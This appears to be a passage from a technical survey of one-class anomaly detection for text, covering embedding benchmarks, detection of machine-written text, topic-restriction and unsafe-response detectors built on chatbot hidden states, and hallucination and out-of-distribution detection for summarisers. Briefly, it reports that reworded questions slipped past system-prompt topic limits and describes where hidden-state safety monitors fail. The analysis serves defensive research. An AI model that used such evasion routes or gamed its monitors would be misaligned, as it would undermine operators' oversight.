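Text-ADBench (Xiao and Fan, revised August 2026) tests one-class methods on newer embeddings, combining 33 embeddings with ten detectors on each of 12 datasets. The embeddings are GloVe averages, two versions of BERT, three OpenAI embedding models, and 27 versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral that differ in pooling and extra training. Seven of the detectors are "shallow", meaning that they work on the embedding as it is. They include the one-class SVM, nearest neighbours, and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours. The three deep detectors, Deep SVDD, an autoencoder and DPAD, train a network on the embeddings. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each vector, with the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. DPAD learns a projection in which the normal data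 are dense.

Their main conclusion is that the quality of the embedding largely determines how well detection works. To check this, one can average each embedding's AUROC over the ten detectors, average each detector's AUROC over the 33 embeddings, and compare the ranges:

| Normal texts | Anomalies | Range over embeddings | Range over detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, earnings and takeovers | other Reuters news | 60.1–92.5 | 71.4–87.6 |
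| Encyclopedia entries on companies | entries on schools, artists, athletes, politicians | 63.5–92.7 | 64.6–87.8 |
| Psychology abstracts | abstracts from six other fields | 39.7–67.2 | 43.2–62.1 |
| Newsgroups other than for-sale | for-sale posts | 46.6–72.0 | 53.1–59.4 |
| Ordinary text messages | spam | 40.3–91.4 | 59.9–81.9 |
| Emails from two Enron accounts | emails from accounts with one email each | 57.7–89.5 | 61.9–87.5 |
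| Positive film sentences, SST-2 | negative ones | 49.0–72.0 | 51.8–71.1 |
| Positive film reviews, IMDB | negative ones | 43.7–56.5 | 40.1–56.8 |

The range over embeddings is wider than the range over detectors on 11 of the 12 datasets, all except IMDB. This exaggerates the difference, because there are 33 embeddings and only ten detectors, and a range over more items tends to be wider. On the other hand, the lowest score in every detector range comes from ECOD, which scores each coordinate of the vector separately, and the detector ranges would be even narrower without it.

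Contrastive training of the embedding model greatly improved detection on Reuters. With averaged token vectors from Llama 2, the AUROC was 61.2% for a version trained only to predict hidden words, 86.7% after contrastive training without labels, and 89.8% after contrastive training with labels. This is probably because contrastive training arranges whole texts by similarity, which predicting words doesn't require.

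Pooling with the vector at the end-of-sequence token did better than averaging over all tokens in most cases. For example, one version of Mistral scored 63.8% on the psychology abstracts with the end-of-sequence vector and 39.7% with the average. But exceptions can be large, as when one version of Llama 3 scored 75.4% with the end-of-sequence vector and 94.8% with the average on encyclopedia entries about athletes.

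Deep detectors had no clear advantage. With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest neighbours averaged 90.7%, the one-class SVM 89.7%, the autoencoder 89.5% and Deep SVDD 85.0%. These figures are optimistic, since picking the best of 33 embeddings takes labelled anomalies. The autoencoder's average over all the embeddings was the highest at 78.9%, followed by LOF at 78.3%, nearest neighbours at 77.7%, the SVM at 74.7% and Deep SVDD at 70.1%. DPAD's average of 75.1% understates the method, because it scored exactly 50% with most of the OpenAI embeddings, as a detector does when it gives every text the same score.

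As in the example of the circle, nearest neighbours did better than a single boundary on some datasets. On the psychology abstracts, with the best embedding for each detector, nearest neighbours reached 80.9%, the SVM 69.1% and Deep SVDD 59.9%. On IMDB, the three reached 73.4%, 63.0% and 54.1%. But the SVM beat nearest neighbours on the Enron emails, 99.2% to 92.8%, and on SST-2, 85.2% to 80.1%, so a single boundary sometimes describes normal text better.

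The methods designed for text performed worse than general-purpose ones. CVDD averaged 71.1% with GloVe and 51.9% with BERT, while LOF reached 74.1% and 76.3% on averages of the same word vectors. Xiao and Fan did not run CVDD on the larger models because processing every token vector would have required too much computation.

They also found that, within a dataset, the AUROC of an embedding paired with a detector is roughly the product of one number for the embedding and one for the detector. From half of the results, they could predict the other half with an average error of 2.5% to 7%, depending on the dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, this took about two seconds instead of 85 minutes. Measuring the first half still requires known anomalies.

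### When anomalies are in the training data

Text-ADBench fits its detectors on clean normal data. NLP-ADBench, an earlier benchmark from 2024, does the same with 70% of the normal texts and keeps the rest for testing. An operator with a large unsorted archive can't fit on clean data, so *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the anomalies in, at about 3% of each dataset, and fits eight detectors on eight embeddings of the mixture.

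| Anomalies | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Email spam | 96.4 |
| False claims about COVID-19 | 95.4 |
| Text-message spam | 88.2 |
| False political statements | 79.2 |
| Hate speech | 64.2 |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 55.9 |

Cao and colleagues, like Text-ADBench, report that the embedding matters, and OpenAI's embeddings gave the best result on all six datasets. MiniLM, a much smaller model, still reached 96.3% on email spam. Such spam is full of web addresses and deliberately mangled drug names, so recognizing it as unusual requires little understanding of the text.

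They also describe nearest neighbours as one of the more robust detectors. This holds on most of their datasets but not on text-message spam, where nearest neighbours scored only 22.9% with one of the OpenAI embeddings. Text-ADBench reports 70.7% with the same embedding and collection of messages, but with clean training data.

This is probably because spam messages resemble one another. If the training data in the circle example contained two anomalies near the centre, 0.1 apart, each would be the other's nearest neighbour, and both would look more normal than any text on the circle. A larger $k$ helps only if it exceeds the number of near-copies, and this dataset has 144 spam messages.

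The result for offensive posts means little, because the dataset has only 21 anomalies among 641 texts. A detector that guesses at random would score between about 37% and 63% in most samples of this size. The hate speech result is based on 124 anomalies and is clearly better than chance, though it is the best of 64 combinations.

### Several embeddings at once

No single embedding was best on every dataset in either benchmark, so *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines several. Its method, MCA², trains one autoencoder per embedding on normal texts. It also trains the compressed vectors to match across embeddings when they come from the same text and to differ when they come from different texts. The autoencoders should then reconstruct an anomaly badly, and its compressed vectors should match poorly. A small network sets each embedding's weight for each text.

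Liu and colleagues tested this on ten datasets from NLP-ADBench and TAD-Bench, with clean training data. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the ten datasets. LUNAR is a nearest-neighbour method that uses a small trained network to turn the distances into a score.

| Detector | BERT | OpenAI, large | Three OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 55.7 | 53.2 | – |
| ECOD | 58.8 | 62.3 | – |
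| Autoencoder | 65.6 | 75.1 | – |
| LOF | 67.8 | 75.6 | – |
| LUNAR | 69.1 | 82.9 | – |
| MCA² | – | – | 87.4 |

These results qualify the finding that the embedding matters more than the detector. Replacing BERT with OpenAI's large model added 14 points with LUNAR, 10 with the autoencoder and nothing with Deep SVDD, which stayed close to chance. With the OpenAI embedding, the choice of detector made a 30-point difference. So the embedding matters most once the detector is reasonably good. Deep SVDD did far better in Text-ADBench, where it reached 99.1% on Reuters, so its results probably depend a lot on how it is trained.

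MCA² had the best AUROC on nine of the ten datasets, counting the better of its two versions on each. The version with three OpenAI embeddings was the best on eight. The other version combines four models from different families and averaged 82.2%, slightly less than LUNAR on a single embedding, although more varied models should complement one another better. Most of the gain seems to come from the matching step. Without it, the AUROC on film reviews fell from 83.8% to 65.9%. Removing the weighting network lowered the results by at most about half a point.

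### A held-out label is mostly a topic

Researchers often call these tests semantic anomaly detection because the anomalies are fluent texts with a different label. That label is usually a topic, which word choice alone can reveal. Averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, reached an AUROC of 97.2% with LOF when separating encyclopedia entries on athletes from those on companies, schools, artists and politicians. The Enron test doesn't directly involve meaning, since its normal class is two people's correspondence.

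The low scores are on the datasets for sentiment, hate speech and offensive posts, where the label is not a topic. Cao and colleagues found that hate speech is scattered among the normal posts, while spam forms its own compact cluster. Whether a post is offensive may depend on sarcasm or on who is speaking to whom, and the embedding of a single post captures little of this information.

Xiao and Fan also gave the chat versions of Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) 100 normal texts as a reference and asked them directly to rate new texts from 0 to 1, ten at a time. Averaged over all 12 datasets, the prompted Mistral scored 55.9%, against 81.1% for an autoencoder on Mistral embeddings. But the prompted Mistral did better on sentiment, scoring 73.1% against the autoencoder's 54.0% on IMDB and 82.1% against 55.6% on SST-2.

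A model that rates texts from a prompt can detect that all the examples are favourable and a new one isn't, even if this difference in sentiment barely changes the embedding. However, these small models from 2023 and 2024 are a weak test of prompting. Llama 3 scored exactly 50% on three datasets, including IMDB, perhaps because 110 long texts did not fit into its context window.

Anomalies of reasoning are even less like a change of topic. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) contrast a typical benchmark anomaly, economic news among sports news, with a sentence that drifts to ethics in a passage on the benefits of AI in healthcare. They define seven types of anomaly within a passage, including sentences in the wrong order, logical contradictions, ambiguous pronouns and lapses in tone. One language model writes the problems, a second checks that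 they are fair, and a third tries to solve them. Each time the third model succeeds, the first writes a harder version.

On problems written by GPT-4o, this procedure lowered GPT-4o's own accuracy from 94.3% to 72.4%. Some of that drop is deliberate, because the procedure stops at a problem that the solving model got wrong. Across problems from four model families, none of the 12 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, found more than 62% of the contradictions. These accuracies are weak evidence about current models, but the anomaly types are useful for checking what "semantic" means in the one-class tests.

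Yoa and colleagues did not run embedding-based detectors in their main experiments, but a detector using the average of a passage's GloVe vectors would score a scrambled passage exactly like the original, for an AUROC of 50%, because the average is the same in any word order. Modern embeddings do depend on word order, but a contradiction in one sentence may still change the vector of a whole passage very little, just as the "not" barely changed the vector of the hotel review.

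### Which class to call normal

Swapping the normal and anomalous classes can change the result a great deal, although the standard test treats the choice of normal class as arbitrary. With for-sale posts as the normal class and the rest of 20 Newsgroups as anomalies, CVDD scored 75.1%. In Text-ADBench, which made for-sale posts the anomalies, CVDD scored 62.6% with the same kind of word vectors. The two studies prepared the text differently, which may explain part of the gap. But for-sale posts are also much alike, while the other 19 groups range from hockey to cryptography, so it is easier to draw a tight boundary around the for-sale posts.

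*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses one-class methods to detect machine-written text. It treats machine writing as normal and human writing as the anomaly, because human writing varies more. In the hidden representations of a RoBERTa model trained with a contrastive loss, the average cosine distance was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts, and 1.60 between a human and a machine text.

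On data that include machine texts altered to avoid detection, the average distance was 0.19 between two machine texts, 0.87 between two human texts, and 0.79 between a human text and a machine text. A distance-based detector fitted on human writing would therefore tend to score machine text as slightly more normal than other human writing. The same effect made hateful tweets look more normal than ordinary ones.

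Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa with the Deep SVDD loss on machine texts only, plus a contrastive loss that pushes human and machine texts apart. The contrastive loss also discourages collapse, because a network that maps every text to the same point can't separate the two groups. But this loss uses human texts, so the method is not purely one-class, and some of its success probably comes from those examples.

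On texts from 27 language models and ten domains, the method had an AUROC of 98.3% and an error rate of 8.9% at the 95% threshold. An ordinary classifier with two classes, human and machine, had an AUROC of 89.0% and an error rate of 75.8%. The method's lead over DeTeCtive, an earlier detector trained on both classes, widened on unfamiliar domains, where the method scored 97.9% and DeTeCtive 76.5%. On text from language models absent from the training data, the method scored 93.4% and DeTeCtive 84.3%.

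They also prove that a two-class classifier can do almost perfectly on its training data but very badly on human writing in general, if the human examples cover only a narrow part of it. For example, 99% of the collected human texts might be news when news is only 10% of what people write. A classifier that recognises human news and labels everything else as machine-written would then be wrong on 1% of the human examples and 90% of real human writing. The theorem establishes only that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it, but the results on unfamiliar domains suggest that something similar happens in practice.

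When machine text is the normal class, the detector labels anything unfamiliar as human. This protects people who write in an unusual way from false accusations. But text from a new language model may also pass as human until someone refits the detector, which may be why the AUROC was lower on unfamiliar models than on unfamiliar domains.

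## A one-class SVM on a chatbot's hidden states, used to keep it on one subject

A chatbot computes hidden representations of every message it receives, so a one-class detector can use those vectors and needs no separate embedding model. Such a detector can be used to keep a chatbot on its subject. For example, a clinic with an appointment-booking assistant does not want it to solve mathematics problems. To prevent this, operators usually list the allowed and forbidden subjects in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts.

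In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 20 open models, giving each the instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants. The largest Qwen3 model refused 99.3% of plainly off-topic questions in English, but only 28.7% after another model had reworded them to look on-topic. A Mistral model refused 76.4% of the reworded questions, but also 27% of the on-topic ones. Models released since then may follow such instructions better.

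Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, tried a check that doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. The idea is that the hidden states of on-topic messages occupy a compact region, and a one-class SVM can learn its boundary.

### Three sets of 20 prompts

Pan used two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with 3 billion parameters, and two subjects, machine learning and AI safety. The procedure has three phases:

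1. *Calibration.* Run 20 on-topic prompts through the model, such as "Discuss the challenges of training very deep neural networks." Record the hidden states and fit a one-class SVM at each layer.
2. *Threshold tuning.* Score 20 labelled prompts, ten on-topic and ten off-topic, and choose the threshold that classifies them most accurately.
3. *Evaluation.* Score 20 new prompts, again ten of each, and flag those that fall below the threshold.

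One on-topic prompt is "What are the components of an LSTM cell?" (an LSTM is an older kind of neural network for sequences). An off-topic prompt is "What is the recipe for a classic margarita?"

Pan plots the results for each layer but gives no table of scores. Performance varied across layers, and several did very well. At the best layer, a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states clearly separated the on-topic prompts from the off-topic ones.

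The strongest claim for the method is that some layers place texts with different meanings in different positions. The two questions above are equally fluent, and both have eight words and begin with "What", so length cannot tell them apart and perplexity under a general language model probably cannot either. The method also needs very little data, and an operator could write 20 examples in an afternoon. Mahalanobis distance had problems with 60 chatbot requests because it needs a covariance matrix, while a one-class SVM needs only the similarities between a new prompt and the fitted ones.

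However, the words "LSTM" and "margarita" alone reveal the subject. In the benchmark by Xiao and Fan, averages of fixed word vectors were enough to pick out encyclopedia entries on athletes. Such averages might do as well here, but Pan ran no baselines, such as word vectors, softmax confidence, likelihood or Mahalanobis distance. The off-topic prompts are also about as far from the subject as possible. A harder test would use questions on one subject as anomalies for the other's detector, such as general machine learning questions for the AI safety detector.

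A single coherent subject is also easy to define as normal. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute their weak results on CLINC150 to its 150 narrow intents, which range from banking to car repair. Together these activate so many general features that the normal data have no distinctive pattern. An assistant with many unrelated tasks would probably have the same problem.

### Details that could change the result

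Pan describes the input to the SVM in two incompatible ways. In one passage the SVM scores the hidden state of every token and averages the scores, and in another it uses only the last token's hidden state. Twenty prompts give hundreds of vectors under the first description, many of them for words such as "the" that appear in prompts on any subject, but only 20 under the second. Most of those 20 are probably for a full stop or a question mark, whose hidden state carries information about the prompt only because the model has processed the words before it.

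Other studies have mixed results on whether the last token or an average over tokens works better. Xiao and Fan usually got better results from the end-of-sequence token than from an average, while Shaheen and Mendelson found the average more stable than the last token.

The calibration prompts that Pan quotes are instructions and statements, while the quoted test prompts are questions. If that holds for the whole dataset, even an on-topic question might look unusual to the SVM. Unlike a threshold based on the calibration prompts, the tuned threshold would compensate for this shift.

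Pan also does not report the kernel or the value of $\nu$, the share of normal examples that the SVM may leave outside its boundary. The experiment used scikit-learn, which sets $\nu$ to 0.5 by default. That setting would leave about half of the calibration prompts outside the boundary, so some other threshold would be necessary.

The procedure is not purely one-class, because it uses ten labelled off-topic prompts to choose the threshold. The choice of threshold affects accuracy, precision and recall, but not AUROC, which needs no threshold. An operator could instead score 20 fresh on-topic prompts and set the threshold at the lowest score. If later on-topic prompts come from the same source, each has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below that threshold, so the false alarm rate would average about 5%, though it could be well above or below that for any particular set of 20.

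### How much a test on 20 prompts can show

Suppose that a layer classified all 20 test prompts correctly. If its true accuracy were $p$, the chance of this would be $p^{20}$. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p^{20} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a detector that is wrong on one prompt in six. The range is wider for each group separately. Zero false alarms on ten on-topic prompts is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 31%, high enough to make a chatbot unusable. Showing at least 99% accuracy by this standard would take 368 correct classifications in a row. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users would send, but Pan had them generated for the experiment.

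Testing many layers also makes it more likely that one scores well by chance. With ten prompts of each kind, random scores reach an AUROC of 77% or more about 2% of the time. If the scores of Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers were independent, at least one layer would reach 77% by chance nearly half of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, and the best layers in Pan's plots may be far above 77%. But the best layer's score on the test set still overstates how well that layer would do on new prompts.

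### Choosing a layer without examples of anomalies

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured how much the choice of layer affects detection in newer and larger models. They fitted detectors on safe responses and tested them on unsafe ones. To compare layers, they converted each hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero, grouped the safe examples into clusters, and scored each response by its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

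- *Llama 3 (8 billion parameters):* the AUROC was 92.4% at layer 8, about 80% at layers 16 to 24, 95.6% at layer 25 and 78.5% at layer 28.
- *GPT-oss (20 billion):* it was 96.6% at layer 20 and 84.2% at layer 22.
- *Gemma 4 (26 billion):* it was 96.3% at layer 12 and 82.8% at layer 25.

Chen and colleagues chose layer 25 for Llama 3, 20 for GPT-oss and 25 for Gemma 4 in advance, by the rule of thumb that middle-to-late layers work best. The chosen layer was the best of those tested for Llama 3 and GPT-oss, but one of the worst for Gemma 4. The two good results may be partly due to the settings, because they selected the number of clusters and features by AUROC at the chosen layer and reused them at the other layers. On Llama 3, the jump from 79.9% at layer 24 to 95.6% at layer 25 seems too large for one layer of processing, so part of it probably reflects the settings.

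The best layer can also change with the subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several scores that use a model's internal states to detect wrong answers. In its tests, layers 30 and 31 were best for mathematics and layers 14 to 16 for history and counting, and the best layer depended more on the subject than on the score. An operator therefore cannot safely tune the layer on one subject and reuse it for another.

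Layers can be compared using normal texts alone. At each layer of Gemma 2, Shaheen and Mendelson took pairs of on-topic texts and measured how many of their strongest internal features the two texts shared. The overlap was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end, where the features depended more on the individual text. This suggests using the middle layers, but features common to all on-topic texts may also be common in off-topic ones.

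Another option is to avoid choosing a layer. When Shaheen and Mendelson checked whether each feature had occurred at the same layer in normal texts, the AUROC averaged 84.5% over 12 pairs of normal and anomalous data. Checking pairs of features in consecutive layers raised it to 91.6%. Sequences over three layers did no better, at 91.3%.

### The SVM against Mahalanobis distance

Chen and colleagues also ran the baselines missing from Pan's experiment, but they tested for unsafe responses instead of topic. They fitted each detector on about 165,000 safe examples, using the hidden state at the last token of the model's response. The table gives the AUROC and the share of unsafe responses caught at a threshold that flags 5% of safe ones. Both are percentages averaged over three kinds of unsafe data.

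| Model | AUROC, SVM | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Caught, SVM | Caught, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 82.9 | 89.2 | 69.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.1 | 91.3 | 18.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.5 | 91.4 | 25.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 85.0 | 84.3 | 56.7 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.6 | 90.1 | 51.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 21.7 | 26.4 |

Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on four of the six models, and the SVM was slightly ahead on one. At the fixed threshold, the SVM caught far more unsafe examples than Mahalanobis distance on Ministral and far fewer on Llama 3, so neither method is a safe choice for every model. The figures for both are somewhat optimistic because Chen and colleagues selected the settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The covariance matrix that Mahalanobis distance uses is easy to estimate with this much data, and any advantage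 the SVM might have with only 20 examples is untested.

Chen and colleagues also tested their cluster method on two harmless datasets unlike anything in the fitting data. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, depending on the model. These flags are false alarms for a safety monitor but would be correct for a chatbot limited to one subject. The low rates on GPT-oss (12%) and Llama 3 (16%) suggest that the method could miss most off-topic text on some models. However, the fitting data covered many subjects, and a narrower set might give a tighter boundary.

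### False statements on the right subject

Pan cites factual errors and hallucinations (fluent but false output) as reasons for the work, but the experiment tests only changes of topic. The sentence "An LSTM cell has seven gates" is false, since the standard design has three, but it is on-topic, so a detector that has learned the region for machine learning has no basis for flagging it.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted OOD scores to detect wrong answers without training on labelled ones. They treat each step of writing as a classification with one class per token in the vocabulary. Each token $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$, and the model's preferred token is the one whose vector gives the highest product with the hidden state $z$. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score compares the preferred token $\hat c$ with a rival $c$:

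$$\frac{(w_{\hat c} - w_c)\cdot z}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

This is the distance $z$ would have to move before the rival token scored higher than the preferred one, divided by the length of $z$. A low average over the rivals and all steps of the answer indicates a likely error.

Suppose the two weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $z$ is (3, 1). The logits are 3 and 1, the softmax confidence is 88% and the score is 0.45. Doubling $z$ to (6, 2) raises the confidence to 98% but leaves the score at 0.45, because the score does not depend on the length of $z$.

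The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers by Llama 3.2 3B.

| Questions | Perplexity | Softmax confidence | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 63.2 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.6 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 72.9 | 66.0 | 75.8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.8 | 60.6 | 67.8 |

The gains over the better baseline are 2 to 4 points. On Qwen2.5 7B, the distance beat perplexity by 5 to 10 points, and softmax confidence was no better than chance. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

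The score measures how clear-cut each choice of token is, so it is closer to softmax confidence than to a one-class boundary. Liu and colleagues did test one use of normal data, with a related score based on the angle between the hidden state and the preferred token's weight vector. Measuring that angle from the average hidden state on CSQA training questions gave an AUROC of 62.8%, compared with 66.1% when measuring it from the origin, which requires no data.

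*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) is closer to anomaly detection in the usual sense. Its method takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token, compresses it to 128 numbers with a small network, and estimates the density of true answers at that point. A low density marks a likely hallucination. The density model is a probabilistic circuit, which combines simple one-dimensional distributions through sums and products and gives a score in a single pass.

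The training uses pairs of true and hallucinated answers, so it is not one-class. One part of the loss raises the density at true answers, and another pushes the density at hallucinated answers at least a fixed margin lower. With the first part alone, the compressing network could raise the density by squeezing every answer towards one point, as Deep SVDD can.

Nielsen and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. The AUROC averaged over the sets was 88% to 92%, depending on the model, compared with 59% to 63% for token likelihood. It was 91% to 98% on three of the sets but only 66% to 81% on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are misconceptions common in the training data. The TruthfulQA results are not far above the 68% that Liu and colleagues reached on that set without labels, using a different small model.

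On one set of conversational questions, the density detector reached 99% with only 100 training examples. This may be because truth is easy to find in the hidden states, or because the true and false answers in that dataset differ in some simpler way. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) gives a reason to suspect the second explanation. It found that detectors using a model's internal states, with settings tuned on one dataset, RAGTruth, did no better than random guessing on another, Dolly. Simple linear classifiers often matched the more complex detectors, probably because all of them relied on cues specific to one dataset.

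## Unfamiliar documents given to a summariser or translator

A summariser or translator writes new text instead of choosing a label, and it will write something for any document it receives. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news and gave it CNN articles. A common failure was to write "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. An operator would want to catch such articles, ideally before the system writes anything.

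### Confidence without classes

Summarisers and translators compute softmax probabilities over the next token. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) point out in *RAINPROOF* that this makes generation a series of classification problems with about a hundred times as many classes as usual. Low confidence in a token often means only that several wordings are possible. A summary of a flood report could begin with "Flooding", "Heavy" or "Hundreds", and a good summariser may give each a probability of 0.3.

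The perplexity of the output has the same weakness. Earlier sections used the perplexity of the text a detector receives, but here it is measured on the text the system writes, given the document. Suppose a good summary has four tokens with probability 0.3 each, which gives a perplexity of 3.3. The copyright notice might have a first token with probability 0.1 and three more with probability 0.95 each, because the rest of a stock phrase is easy to predict. Its perplexity is 1.8, so the failed summary looks more normal than the good one.

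The BBC summariser produced summaries with lower perplexity for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles, so using perplexity to detect the unfamiliar articles gave an AUROC of 42.4%, worse than guessing.

### One average vector and one bell curve

Ren and colleagues detected unfamiliar documents from the hidden representations of PEGASUS, Google's summariser. Its encoder processes the document and its decoder writes the summary. They averaged the encoder's last-layer vectors over the document's tokens, and the decoder's over the summary's tokens. They then fitted one Gaussian to the document vectors of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the vectors of the articles' human-written summaries. The anomaly score of a new document is the Mahalanobis distance either from its vector to the centre of the first Gaussian, or from its generated summary's vector to the centre of the second.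 The method uses no class labels, so each Gaussian has a single mean rather than one per class.

They also proposed a relative version, which subtracts the distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ to a background bell curve fitted to general web text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

The relative score is a likelihood ratio applied to vectors instead of words. If two documents both have squared distance 30 from the BBC average, but squared distances 40 and 12 from the web average, their relative scores are 30 − 40 = −10 and 30 − 12 = 18. Only the second looks more like general web text than like a BBC article.

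The table gives AUROCs in percent. Newsroom contains articles from 38 publishers, and SAMSum contains casual dialogues.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4 | 66.5 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, document | 65.1 | 79.9 | 99.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, document | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis, summary | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |

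The relative score helps most on documents from other news publishers, the near OOD case. Like the ratio for words, it assumes that anomalies resemble the background text, and this assumption can make detection worse. In a similar test on an English–French translator, legal sentences got an AUROC of 38.9% with the relative distance and 51.1% with the plain one. The legal text was probably not very unfamiliar, since nearly half of its distinct words also occurred in a sample of the training data, more than for any other test set.

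### Several clusters under one bell curve

Darrin and colleagues object that fitting a single bell curve assumes the normal data form a single cluster. In text classification, one can fit a curve per class, but a text generator has no classes. They plotted the encoder vectors of two translation models in two dimensions and found several clusters in the normal data. A text that falls between the clusters can then look more normal than the normal texts.

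Their alternative needs only the model's output probabilities. At each step, it compares the distribution over all possible next tokens with a uniform one, then averages the results over the output. A second version averages the distributions instead, then finds the closest match among the averages for about a thousand or more normal texts. They tested both versions on translation models given text in a related language (such as Catalan instead of Spanish) or on a new subject, and on a customer-service chatbot given other kinds of conversation.

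| Score | New language | New subject | New conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output | 78 | 73 | 65 |
| Softmax confidence, averaged | 87 | 79 | 66 |
| Mahalanobis, encoder vectors | 92 | 78 | 84 |
| Comparison with uniform | 95 | 85 | 79 |
| Closest normal text | 88 | 86 | 86 |

Mahalanobis distance still beat likelihood on all three kinds of shift, so the objection limits the method but does not rule it out. The best output score beat Mahalanobis distance by 2 to 8 points. On BLOOMZ, a general multilingual model whose training data did not deliberately include German, the scores that need no normal examples ranged from 50% to 59% at recognising German. Mahalanobis distance reached 66%, and the closest-match score reached 71%.

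### Unfamiliar documents and bad output

A summariser trained on BBC articles may do well on another news source, so rejecting every unfamiliar document can be overly cautious. Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets, then measured how well perplexity and the relative distance of the summary tracked those ratings. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the BBC articles, the correlation with quality was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for relative distance. On all four datasets combined, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for relative distance, and adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415.

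Distance from the normal data barely predicted which BBC summaries were good, and in the GEM experiment it did not predict an agent's mistakes on familiar apps. It became useful only in a mixture of sources, where the model summarised documents from the unfamiliar ones worse.

Darrin and colleagues measured how a translator's average quality changes when a detector filters its inputs, with the threshold set to accept 80% of normal sentences. They used BLEU, which scores word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. On new subjects, Mahalanobis distance removed 62.7% of the unfamiliar sentences, but average BLEU went from 43.3 to 43.1 because the system had translated most of the removed sentences as well as the rest. Likelihood removed only 24.2% of the unfamiliar sentences but raised average BLEU to 47.5. On new languages, where the translations were much worse before filtering, Mahalanobis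 distance raised overall BLEU from 50.1 to 55.3.

### Six detectors on one summariser

In early 2026, Hofmann and colleagues returned to PEGASUS and the BBC dataset XSUM to compare one-class, density-based and output scores on the same model. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Deep SVDD is the one-class method from the embedding benchmarks, and AP-OOD is their own method. All figures are AUROCs in percent, and the Reddit column contains informal personal stories.

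| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Document vectors* | | | | | |
| Nearest neighbour | 54.3 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 80.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.0 | 86.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 88.4 |
| Deep SVDD | 75.8 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 91.6 |
| AP-OOD | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| *Summary* | | | | | |
| Perplexity | 41.7 | 52.9 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 63.8 |
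| Entropy | 59.8 | 76.9 | 93.4 | 87.1 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.7 | 87.4 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 86.0 |
| Deep SVDD | 66.6 | 93.5 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 88.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 74.2 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 97.3 | 88.5 |
| AP-OOD | 93.5 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 96.4 |

When they use document vectors, the four detectors differ by at most one point on the dialogues but by up to 43 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are the closest to BBC news. At a threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, Mahalanobis distance also accepts 92.2% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Deep SVDD accepts 74.2% and AP-OOD accepts 12.9%.

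Nearest neighbours can handle any number of clusters, yet they did worst on document vectors. If the main problem were that Mahalanobis distance fits a single bell curve, nearest neighbours should have beaten it. The more likely cause is the averaging of token vectors, which happens before any of the other three detectors processes the document.

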